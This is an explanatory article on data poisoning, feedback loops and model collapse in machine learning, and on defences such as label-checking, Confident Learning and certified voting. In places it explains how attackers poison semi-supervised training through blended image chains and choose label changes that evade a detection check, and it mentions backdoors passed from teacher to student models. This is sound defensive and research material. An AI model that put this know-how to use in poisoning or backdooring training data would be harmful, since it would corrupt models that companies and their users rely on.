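Now suppose an attacker also flips 20% of the remaining correct dog labels in every generation. Each correct label has a 0.8 chance of surviving a generation, so after *n* generations the share of wrong labels is

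1 − 0.8^*n*

This gives error rates of 20%, 36%, 48.8% and 59.0% for the first four generations. The rate grows because the attacker adds new errors in each generation, while the models only pass on the ones they inherit. If the attacker stopped after the third generation, the error rate would stay at about 48.8%.

The company could instead store only the model's most likely label. With a 20% error, that label is "dog" for every dog, so all the new labels are correct and the error disappears in one generation. If an attacker flips 20% of the new labels each generation, the error starts from zero each time and never exceeds 20%.

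The same rule can also turn a partial error into a nearly total one. Suppose the collection includes 50 pictures of greyhounds, a breed the model can recognise, and 30 of them are labelled "cow". The model gives greyhounds a 60% probability of being cows, so "cow" is its most likely answer for every greyhound. If the company uses the model to label 250 new greyhound pictures, all 250 labels will be wrong. Including the original 50 pictures, 280 of 300 labels are then wrong, or 93%.

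| How the company labels new pictures | Wrong labels at the start | Wrong labels among new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the probabilities | 20% of dogs | 20% |
| Draws from the probabilities, with new flips each time | 20% of dogs | 36%, then 48.8%, then 59.0% |
| Stores the most likely label | 20% of dogs | 0% |
| Stores the most likely label | 60% of greyhounds | 100% |

The error that took over began with 30 wrong labels, fewer than the 200 behind the error that vanished. Storing only the most likely label removes an error that affects less than half of a recognisable group, and spreads one that affects more than half to the whole group. A company that switched to this rule after the attacker's third generation, when the error was at 48.8%, would erase it, but switching one generation later, at 59.0%, would result in every dog being labelled a cow.

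Correcting the errors early also takes far fewer labels. Before the model labels any greyhounds, adding 11 correctly labelled ones would put the right answer ahead by 31 to 30. Afterwards, it would take 261. Even correcting all 30 original mistakes would no longer be enough, because 250 wrong labels would still outnumber 50 right ones.

### Feedback that favours the majority

Storing only a model's most likely label for each example removes minority labels, whether they are wrong or right. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers who could be nurses or doctors. If the training data has two nurses for every doctor and nothing in the pictures tells them apart, the most likely label is always "nurse", so every doctor will be labelled a nurse and the next model will learn from those labels. Drawing labels at random according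 to the model's predicted probabilities would keep the ratio at two to one.

Taori and Hashimoto also worked out how far such a bias can grow when people continue to label some of the data. In each round, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels *k*, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most by which any model exaggerates a bias in its own training data. The models' bias then never exceeds that of the human labels by more than

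δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

A short calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the bias of the training data has settled at *B* above that of the human labels. The model's answers are then at most *B* + δ above it. These answers make up a share *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the new data, and the human labels make up the rest, so

*B* = (*B* + δ) × *k* / (*m* + *k*), which gives *B* = δ*k*/*m*

The model adds another δ, for a total of δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. If the model labels half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if it labels 80%, the limit is 5δ. If people label nothing, there is no limit. The formula measures bias relative to the human labels, so it leaves out errors that those labels already contain. It also assumes that δ doesn't increase as the collection grows.

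In one experiment by Taori and Hashimoto, half of the pictures showed dogs and the rest showed nine other classes. They trained a network on 50,000 pictures, then added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds and retrained it each time. When the network labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. The network's accuracy improved in both cases because it had more data.

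The dogs did not take over, although this network always gave its most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto explain this stability by earlier findings that networks which fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce its mix of labels, even on new pictures that are hard for them to classify. Such networks behave somewhat as if they were drawing labels at random. A real classifier may therefore reproduce part of a 20% error that an ideal learner would remove.

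A second experiment was much less stable. Models described what people in photographs were doing and whether they were male or female. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the labels were "female" (about 70% overall). The first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when they labelled half. For activities with mostly male labels, the models' answers shifted towards "male".

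The formula correctly predicted trouble here. With δ at about 20 points, even the limit for half-human labelling was above 100%. But 20 points of the 27-point rise in bias came from the first model, before any feedback. A company could have found most of the problem at once by comparing that model's answers with its training labels.

Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using random sampling, which draws words roughly according to the model's probabilities, and beam search, which looks for the most likely sequence. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

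Training the model until it nearly memorised its data reduced the final beam-search figure to 0.8, as we would expect from the explanation for the dog experiment. But it also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so it isn't a practical remedy. Feedback also sometimes reduced an unwanted trait. With beam search, the share of toxic answers fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, although 23% of the texts in the original data were toxic.

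### An error that spreads during training

A model can also label data for itself while it is still training. In semi-supervised learning, people label a few pictures and the model guesses labels for the rest. When the model is confident enough about a guess, the training program treats that guess as a label and trains the model on it.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed how to exploit this without supplying any labels. Suppose an attacker wants the model to call a particular greyhound a cow. The attacker takes a cow picture that is in the labelled set and blends it with the greyhound picture in many small steps:

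blend = (1 − α) × cow + α × greyhound, with α rising from 0 to 1

The attacker then adds the blends to the unlabelled pictures. The model first learns the real cow. The nearest blend looks almost identical, so the model labels it "cow" too, which makes the next blend easier to label the same way. In one training run, the model had learned the first picture in the chain after about ten passes through the data, and the label reached the last picture after about 80.

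When 0.1% of the unlabelled pictures were poisoned (about 50 pictures for CIFAR-10), the attack succeeded in 43 of 64 trials (67%). At 0.5%, it succeeded in 58 of 64 (91%). The models' accuracy on other pictures didn't fall.

The label reaches the target only if the blends form an unbroken chain from the starting picture. When Carlini put too few blends near the target, the label spread about nine tenths of the way and stopped. The best arrangement had three times as many blends near the starting picture as near the target. The attack also works better when the attacker knows one of the labelled pictures. When the attacker didn't know any and poisoned 1% of the unlabelled pictures, the target got the chosen label in only half of the trials, although it always got some wrong label.

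The most accurate methods were the easiest to attack. Models trained with older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy, rarely gave the attacker's answer. Carlini suspects that better methods are more vulnerable because they learn more from unlabelled pictures. More human labels sometimes helped. With MixMatch, the attack succeeded in 5 of 8 trials when the model had 40 labelled pictures and in 1 of 8 when it had 4,000. With FixMatch, a more accurate method, it succeeded in 7 of 8 trials with either number of labels. Eight trials are too few for precise rates, but the difference between old and new methods is large.

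All four premises hold in this attack, since the model learns its own mistake, nothing corrects it, and each wrong label helps to produce the next. But the error spreads only along the path the attacker built, so the model doesn't go on to label all the other dogs as cows.

### Students that correct their teachers

A model trained on another model's labels often learns only some of the errors in them. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models such as GPT-4 on labels from much weaker ones, such as a fine-tuned GPT-2. The strong models consistently did better than the weaker models, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) recounts. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

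*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a formula from earlier work for when a student improves on its teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that must be small for the formula to guarantee an improvement. A student therefore gains by disagreeing with its teacher, as long as it does so mostly where the teacher is wrong.

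Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of dogs at random. A student that learns to call all of them dogs disagrees with the teacher on 20% of dogs and makes no mistakes. Now suppose greyhounds make up 20% of the dogs, and a second teacher calls every greyhound a cow. A student that can recognise greyhounds will fit these labels perfectly by copying the mistake. It never disagrees with its teacher, and it gets the same 20% of dogs wrong. (The theory usually measures error in other ways, such as squared error, but the logic of the two cases is the same.)

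The two teachers are equally accurate, but only the first one's mistakes disappear. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for students that learn in a linear way. The student inherits the part of the error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

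A more capable student can therefore do worse. A simple model that can't tell greyhounds from other dogs would label the greyhounds "dog" too, because 80% of the animals in that group have that label.

Many theories of weak-to-strong generalisation rely on the student having some advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, heavier or different penalties on complexity, and stopping training before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. With these advantages, the student can improve greatly on the teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in simplified two-layer networks the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's. In that case, cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth.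 The paper also identifies conditions under which the student improves less or not at all.

This offers little reassurance about deliberate poisoning. An attacker who wants a model to make a particular mistake will usually make the wrong labels consistent, and consistent errors are the easiest for a student to copy. The student that advertised Gibble even more often than its teacher had learned a consistent pattern of this kind.

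A company also needs some reliable labels to tell whether its student has corrected the teacher's errors. Li and Cai constructed two situations where the inputs, the teachers' labels and the students' answers are all identical, but the true answers differ. In one, the student is better than a given teacher, and in the other it is worse. Comparing several teachers helps only with errors that they don't all share. If they all label greyhounds as cows, their agreement looks like evidence that the label is right.

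### Collapse without an attacker

Models can also get worse over generations when nobody has poisoned the training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. It mainly concerns models that generate new text or pictures, whereas the classifiers described above label pictures they did not create.

Suppose an image generator learns from 1,000 dog pictures, one of which shows a greyhound, and then produces 1,000 pictures to train the next generator. Even if it has learned the proportions exactly, the chance that none of the new pictures shows a greyhound is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next generator has no greyhound pictures to learn from and can't pass any on. Shumailov and colleagues describe an early stage in which rare things disappear and a late stage in which the output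 varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data. Imperfect training methods and models that are too simple for the data can add further errors.

The same chance effect applies to labels that a company draws at random. With 1,000 dogs in each generation, the 20% share of wrong labels typically moves up or down by about 1.3 percentage points at a time. Eventually the share reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, which takes about 1,000 generations on average. There is a 20% chance that all the dogs end up labelled as cows. Over a handful of generations, though, it is accurate to say that the errors are "copied unchanged".

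Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on encyclopaedia articles, then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. Later generations were worse at predicting the original articles. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

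The popular press soon described model collapse as poisoning, for instance in Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models*, but Shumailov and colleagues treat data poisoning as a separate problem with a malicious cause. The distinction is useful because model collapse removes rare material indiscriminately, while a targeted attacker adds a particular error. Model collapse could even counteract poisoning, since it might remove rare poisoned examples too.

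Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, report an unusually severe case. They retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion five times on sets of 900 correctly captioned faces, some real and some generated by the model in the previous round. By the fifth round the model produced badly distorted faces, even when it had generated only 30 of the 900 images.

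Retraining on real faces alone caused no such damage, so the generated faces were probably responsible. In a test that used only generated faces, replacing the worst of them in each round didn't help. Five further rounds on real faces repaired much of the damage, but some of the new faces were still distorted. The experiment used one model and small training sets, and it found much more damage from such a low share of generated faces than most other work would suggest.

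### Keeping the original data

Many early experiments on model collapse threw away the old data after each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to everything collected before. For a simple linear model whose first generation has an average error of *E*, they give these results:

- If new data replaces old data, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*.
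- If data accumulates, the error is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*, which never exceeds 1.645 × *E*.

After ten generations, the error is 10 times *E* with replacement and 1.55 times *E* with accumulation. This is because generation *n* contributes only 1/*n* of the accumulated data, so its random errors have 1/*n* of the effect, or 1/*n*² when squared.

Experiments with small language models gave matching results. The models' loss on a collection of children's stories rose when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. A face generator still got slowly worse when data accumulated, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

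Accumulation stops new random errors from piling up, but it helps less when the original labels are poisoned, because it keeps the poisoned data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula for the model's weights, the errors from each generation are divided by that generation's number. Errors in the original data are divided by one, so they keep their full effect however many generations follow.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing real and synthetic data isn't enough in any case. They define synthetic data as any training data that follows a different distribution from the real data, which includes data with labels from an incorrect rule. Their result therefore covers a teacher that makes systematic mistakes. For a simple linear model with plenty of data, the error is approximately

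σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here σ² is the random noise in the labels, *d* the number of features, *n* the number of examples and *p* the share of synthetic data, while *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels is from the true one. Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at *p*²*c*².

Dohmatob and colleagues stress that this happens with as little as 1% synthetic data. They are right, but the remaining error is only *c*²/10,000 at 1%, compared with *c*²/25 at 20% and *c*²/4 at 50%. Whether a small share matters depends on how wrong the labels are and how much accuracy the company needs. The formula also applies to models that predict numbers, where wrong labels shift the average, but they sometimes have no effect on a classifier that chooses the most common label.

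They found similar patterns in small neural networks trained on handwritten digits, and the harm was often greater in larger networks. When they trained GPT-2 models on children's stories, even moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but didn't train for long enough to see this happen.

The two results are compatible, because the error can stay within a limit, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues show, and still be higher than it would be with real data alone, as Dohmatob and colleagues show. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two research teams looked at the same graph, on which the error doubled and then levelled off, and disagreed about whether collapse had occurred or been avoided.

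Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic collapse is unlikely because developers don't delete existing internet data after training each model. They expect models to lose some rare material, but can't predict how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study.

### What matters in 2026

Recent work has moved from studying whether collapse happens to studying the conditions that cause it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier research identified: the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep, and how the amount of training data changes over time.

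Researchers still disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero. It also shows that collapse can happen arbitrarily fast when those assumptions don't hold. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares are not enough. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model remained stable when 90% of each generation's data was fresh. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, while *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that careful use of synthetic data has sometimes improved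 models.

These differences partly reflect different models, definitions and ways of mixing data, so no single percentage is safe for everyone. It can also be hard to tell which data is human. Scientific American describes a study in which paid online workers summarised medical abstracts, and about a third of the 46 summaries showed signs of ChatGPT use, so a company that buys human labels to correct its model may be getting another model's answers.

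The source of the synthetic data matters as well as its share. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) analysed networks of models that learn from one another. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit, relative to the error from training on the same amount of real data, as the rounds of training continue indefinitely.

Suppose companies A and B train their classifiers only on each other's labels, with no fixed source of data. Small random errors build up in this closed loop, and both models collapse. Company C trains on human labels plus some from B. Its model collapses too, even if most of its labels come from people, because B's errors keep growing and C keeps learning from them. Company D learns only from a good model that never changes, and its model doesn't collapse even though it uses no human labels.

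Wu, Zhou and Su proved this for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models. Adding a single connection can change the outcome for a whole network. If the fixed model that supplies all the others starts learning from one of them, and no other fixed source reaches it, every model that depends on it can collapse.

Their analysis assumes that every model starts from correct data, so a stable source in their sense is also a reasonably good one. Poisoning breaks that assumption. If company D's unchanging teacher labels greyhounds as cows, its errors won't build up as they do in the loop between A and B, but every new student will get the same wrong labels.

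## Finding wrong labels and limiting their effect

A company can look for wrong labels before it trains a model, train in a way that limits the effect of a few wrong labels, or test the finished model for the errors they cause. Each defence relies on something free of those errors, such as the labels of similar pictures, a model trained on other data, or a test set that people have checked. If that contains the errors too, the defence can fail or make things worse.

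### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

A nearest-neighbour check turns each picture into a list of features and finds the *k* other pictures with the most similar features. The picture's score is the share of these neighbours that have a different label:

score = (neighbours with a different label) / *k*

Suppose *k* is 20 and a dog picture has the label "cow". If 18 of its neighbours have the label "dog", the score is 0.9. The company might review or delete every picture that scores above 0.5.

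The check works if most of the labels in each neighbourhood are right. In the previous section's example, 30 of the 50 greyhounds were labelled "cow". If a greyhound's neighbours are all greyhounds, a correctly labelled one has a different label from 30 of the other 49, so its score averages 0.61. A mislabelled one has a different label from only 20 of the other 49, so its score averages 0.41. The company would therefore tend to delete the right labels and keep the wrong ones. The near-identical copies of TikTok made a check of this type fail in the same way.

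A prototype check compares each picture with the average features of every class. Thirty greyhounds mislabelled as "cow" hardly change the average of a class with more than 1,000 pictures, so a greyhound that looks more like a dog than a cow will still be closer to the dog average. But the check can also flag a correctly labelled dog that looks unusual.

### Confident Learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a model's probabilities to find wrong labels. The method has four steps:

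1. Split the collection into four parts, train a model on three of them and record its probabilities for the fourth. Repeat this until every picture has probabilities from a model that didn't train on it.
2. For each class, average the model's probability for that class over all pictures with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each picture to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several, choose the most probable of those classes.
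4. Flag the picture if that class differs from its label.

The first step is necessary because a network can memorise the wrong labels it trains on. The thresholds let the method find errors that the model's most likely answer would miss. Suppose workers label 600 of the 1,000 dogs "cow", picked at random, and label every cow correctly. If dogs and cows are easy to tell apart, an ideal learner gives each dog a probability of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cow", and gives each cow a probability of 1 for "cow". The thresholds are then

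dog: 0.4

cow: (1,000 × 1 + 600 × 0.6) / 1,600 = 0.85

Each mislabelled dog reaches the dog threshold but not the cow threshold, so the method flags all 600, even though the model's most likely answer is "cow" for every dog.

This works because the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the animal's class, not on the particular picture. The greyhound labels violate that assumption. If 30 of the 50 greyhounds are labelled "cow" and all other labels are right, both thresholds are about 0.99. An ideal learner that recognises greyhounds gives them a probability of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cow", so they reach neither threshold and the method flags none of them.

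In the study of ten standard collections described earlier, people confirmed errors in only about half of the flagged labels they reviewed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors Confident Learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not closely match the ones people recognised. A company that can afford it should therefore send flagged pictures to a reviewer instead of deleting them automatically.

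### Features from a model that never saw the labels

Dey and Islam tested how much these checks depend on where the features come from. They used the FLIP backdoors described earlier, each made with 1,500 wrong labels in CIFAR-10.

They measured each check by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen mislabelled picture a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect check gets 1.

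In the attack that made a network classify marked dogs as cats, the neighbour check scored 0.546, barely better than guessing, when it used features from the poisoned network. It scored 0.967 when it used features from DINOv2, a public image model trained on unlabelled pictures.

The poisoned network's features were poor because training had adapted them to the wrong labels. To fit a picture of a dog labelled "cat", the network gives it cat-like features, so its neighbours are cats and the label looks right. Dey and Islam confirmed this by training the same type of network on correct labels, which raised the score to 0.995. The result shows that such networks' features aren't always bad for this purpose, although a company with correct labels wouldn't need the check.

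Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious pictures and retrained the network. They compared a prototype check on DINOv2 features with SPECTRE, a defence that looks for unusual groups of pictures in the poisoned network's features. In the truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class and reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.0%. The prototype check deleted 6% of the pictures and reduced it to 0.2%. The network was also more accurate on ordinary pictures after the prototype check (92.2%) than after SPECTRE (90.9%).

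On the harder dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE again deleted 20% and left an attack success rate of 51.3%. The prototype check deleted 5.5% and left a success rate of 24.3%. SPECTRE would have found the wrong labels about as efficiently as the prototype check on this attack if it had been run with the affected class specified, but a company wouldn't normally know which class that was.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Success after the prototype check | Source pictures that could pass the neighbour check |
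|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks called deer | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Cars called trucks | 99.4% | 24.6% | 72 |
| Cats called dogs | 94.4% | 24.4% | 82 |
| Dogs called cats | 94.7% | 24.3% | 265 |

About a quarter of the attack's effect remained on three of the four pairs. For dogs and cats, this slightly overstates the backdoor's remaining effect, because a network trained on correct labels also misclassified 6.1% of the marked dogs as cats.

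The last column counts pictures that an attacker could relabel without raising suspicion. For each dog, for example, Dey and Islam checked whether at least half of its neighbours were cats. They could calculate the count before any attack, and it separated the one pair where the check removed the backdoor from the three where it didn't. But 29 of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam tested only one of those. Among the other three pairs they tested, a higher count didn't mean that more of the attack survived.

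### When better detection gives a less safe model

A better detection score did not always lead to a safer model. On the dog and cat pictures, Confident Learning had an AUROC of 0.959 and the prototype check had 0.951. When each method deleted the same number of pictures, the retrained network classified 67.3% of marked dogs as cats after Confident Learning, and 25.7% after the prototype check.

The AUROC measures the whole ranking of 50,000 pictures, but the company deletes only the few thousand at the top. A method can rank most correct labels below most wrong ones and still put too many correct labels at the top. Confident Learning also had the higher AUROC for cars and trucks, so the less effective method had the higher score on two of the four pairs. Companies should judge a check by retraining the model and testing it, although a company that doesn't know the trigger can't directly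 measure how well a backdoor works.

The ranking of the checks also changed when the attacker knew which one the company used. Dey and Islam chose label changes that would evade the prototype check, which then found only 1.4% of them. The simpler neighbour check found 58.5% of the same changes. The neighbour check was harder to evade, since only 5 changes could stay below its limit, compared with 579 for the prototype check.

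However, evading the check made the attack much weaker. Against these more careful attackers, deleting 5% of the data lowered the success rate by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to between 14% and 24%. Even without deletion, the rate was far below the usual 94.7%. Dey and Islam's attacker only chose which labels to change and didn't redesign the attack around the check, so a more determined attacker might succeed more often.

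The check adds little training time where a suitable public model exists. Including retraining, it took about 8% longer than training the network once. SPECTRE took twice as long as a single training run because it needs a poisoned network to examine first. But DINOv2 already recognised CIFAR-10's kinds of objects well. Dey and Islam didn't test medical scans or satellite pictures, where its features may be less useful, and they used one network design and one working trigger.

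### A vote with a guarantee

A check can miss wrong labels, so some defences guarantee that a model's answer won't change as long as the number of poisoned examples stays below a limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on the example itself, so an attacker who changes one example can't move the others.

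Suppose the company trains nine models, and seven call a picture a dog while two call it a cow. If each wrong label is in only one part, it can change at most one vote. Two wrong labels could reduce the lead to 5–4, and a third could reverse it to 4–5. The answer is therefore safe against any two label changes, whichever labels the attacker picks. In general, the number of safe changes is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

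If a tie would go to the runner-up, the company subtracts one from the lead before dividing. If ten models vote 7–3, the answer is safe against two changes when ties go to the winner, but only one when they go to the runner-up.

The company can calculate this number from data that may already be poisoned. If an attacker changed no more than this number of labels, the models would have given the same answer without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes the models would have made anyway.

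More models allow a larger guarantee, but each model has less data to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test pictures were guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| What the attacker can change | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
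| Labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| Anything | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Anything | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Anything | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

When only the labels are in doubt, every model can learn its features from all 50,000 pictures without their labels, and it needs its own part of the data only for the labels. This keeps accuracy high. When the pictures are in doubt too, each of 1,000 models has only about 50 pictures to learn from. The version of the defence for this second case also counts a changed label as two changes, because one example is removed and another is added, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four wrong labels.

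The best guarantee in the table covers 0.8% of the labels, about a quarter as many as Dey and Islam changed. Guarantees can cover a much larger share on easier tasks. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version guaranteed that every correct answer would stay correct even if 5,952 of the 13,007 labels were changed.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of *N* examples can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If that is true, the number of poisoned examples that voting can withstand is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided the voting models learn from as few examples as possible.

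### Newer guarantees and training methods

Levine and Feizi's calculation assumes that one wrong label is always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues count how many label changes each model can withstand. In the 7–2 example, the attacker has to change three votes. If changing each one takes at least ten wrong labels, the attacker needs at least 30, so the answer is safe against 29 changes instead of two.

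This makes it possible to use far fewer models. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 10 models guaranteed half of the correct answers against 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. For handwritten digits, the guarantee covered 356 changes with 12 models and only 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all the data often did better than a vote. These figures are exact only for infinitely wide networks, so they don't show whether a company with an ordinary network should split its data.

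*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) gets its guarantees by adding random noise during training, including some random label changes. For handwritten 1s and 7s, the method guaranteed more than 45% of the answers when 2% of the training examples were poisoned. An earlier method gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% were poisoned. The new guarantee also assumes a limit on how much the attacker alters each picture, so it doesn't cover a poisoned example that looks completely different from the original.

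Another approach is to train the model on simulated attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) repeatedly find the examples that most influence a support vector machine's boundary, flip the labels of a random few of them, and adjust the machine to the altered data so that it depends less on any single label.

They tested this on film reviews after flipping the most influential 40% of the training labels. Their method reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a fine-tuned language model. But an ordinary support vector machine scored 85.8%, so the simulated attacks added less than one point. A method that corrected labels using their nearest neighbours did worst, at 70.6%. The simulated attacks helped more on a small artificial data set with 25% of the labels flipped, where they raised the support vector machine's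 accuracy from 71.7% to 76.8%.

### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one label from "dog" to "cow" gives the file a different hash, so a company that stored the original hash safely can tell that the file has changed. A digital signature also shows whose private key was used to sign that version.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the labels were right. If a worker mislabels 200 dogs on Monday and the company hashes the collection on Tuesday, the hash will keep matching as long as the collection, including the wrong labels, stays the same. A company can also buy a poisoned collection with a correct hash and sign it.

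Once the company has found an error, records of who supplied and labelled each picture let it recheck everything from the worker who mislabelled the 200 dogs. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and international partners including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommends keeping a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, and having whoever changes the data sign the new version. The guidance acknowledges that information about a file's origin can't establish whether its content is true.

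### Counting errors by class

Some poisoning will get past all of these defences, so the company also needs to test the finished model. A table of errors by class can reveal a targeted attack that overall accuracy hides. Suppose people have carefully relabelled the company's 400 test pictures, and the model gives these answers:

| Actual animal | Called dog | Called cow | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
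| Greyhound | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Other dog | 184 | 6 | 3% |
| Cow | 6 | 194 | 3% |

The model's overall accuracy is 94.75%, which might seem acceptable. A table with one row for dogs and one for cows would show a 7.5% error rate for dogs but would not single out greyhounds. To do that, the company has to choose the groups in advance or examine the mistakes individually.

The test set also needs enough pictures of each small group. If a model gets 20% of greyhounds wrong, there is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that it makes no mistakes on ten of them. With 30 greyhounds, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

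### Checking labels that a model supplied

The best time to make this table for a teacher is before it labels anything. A teacher that gets 90% of greyhounds wrong would mislabel about 225 of 250 new greyhound pictures, and the student's own training data would then make those errors look normal. If the company keeps the original pictures and human labels, it can also replace a bad teacher and label everything again.

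The company can have a second model label the same pictures and have a person review those on which the models disagree. Suppose each model mislabels 5% of the 10,000 farm photographs and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 950 pictures, and both would be wrong on only about 25. But the comparison can't catch errors that both models share, and even models from different companies may have training data or a teacher in common.

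Dey and Islam's results suggest a similar precaution, checking the teacher's labels with features from a model that wasn't trained on those labels. Dey and Islam mention that an attack could come through a shared teacher's labels, but they tested only labels that the attack had changed directly.

Reading or filtering a teacher's answers works for errors that appear in them, such as the Gibble advertisement. It can miss traits passed on through subliminal learning, because removing suspicious answers doesn't remove slight differences in how often the teacher chose the remaining answers.

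The company can reduce this risk by choosing a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. It should also test each finished student for the behaviour the company is worried about, even if that behaviour never appeared in the training data. These tests could still miss a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger.

Outside developers may know more about how they trained a teacher model. The joint guidance advises companies to track the data behind each generation of models, and to ask developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate has limited value because a developer can honestly sign it when the data contains poison that the developer hasn't found.

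### What official guidance and the law require

The NIST taxonomy from Vassilev and colleagues gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, and is meant to inform later standards. NIST published the final version on 24 March 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST described the 2024 version as voluntary, and the final version doesn't create legal duties either.

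The joint guidance on data security, also a set of recommendations, followed on 22 May 2025, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). Besides the hashes, signatures and records described above, it advises organisations to check data for malicious or inaccurate material before storing it, restrict who can change it, and repeat their risk assessments regularly.

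Segre's *Envenenar la IA* explains that Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their training data, and that Article 10 requires developers to check where the data came from and how it was collected. Both requirements apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing both articles.

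The law firm VdA gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A developer selling a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays would probably have until then to meet the Act's requirements on poisoned data.
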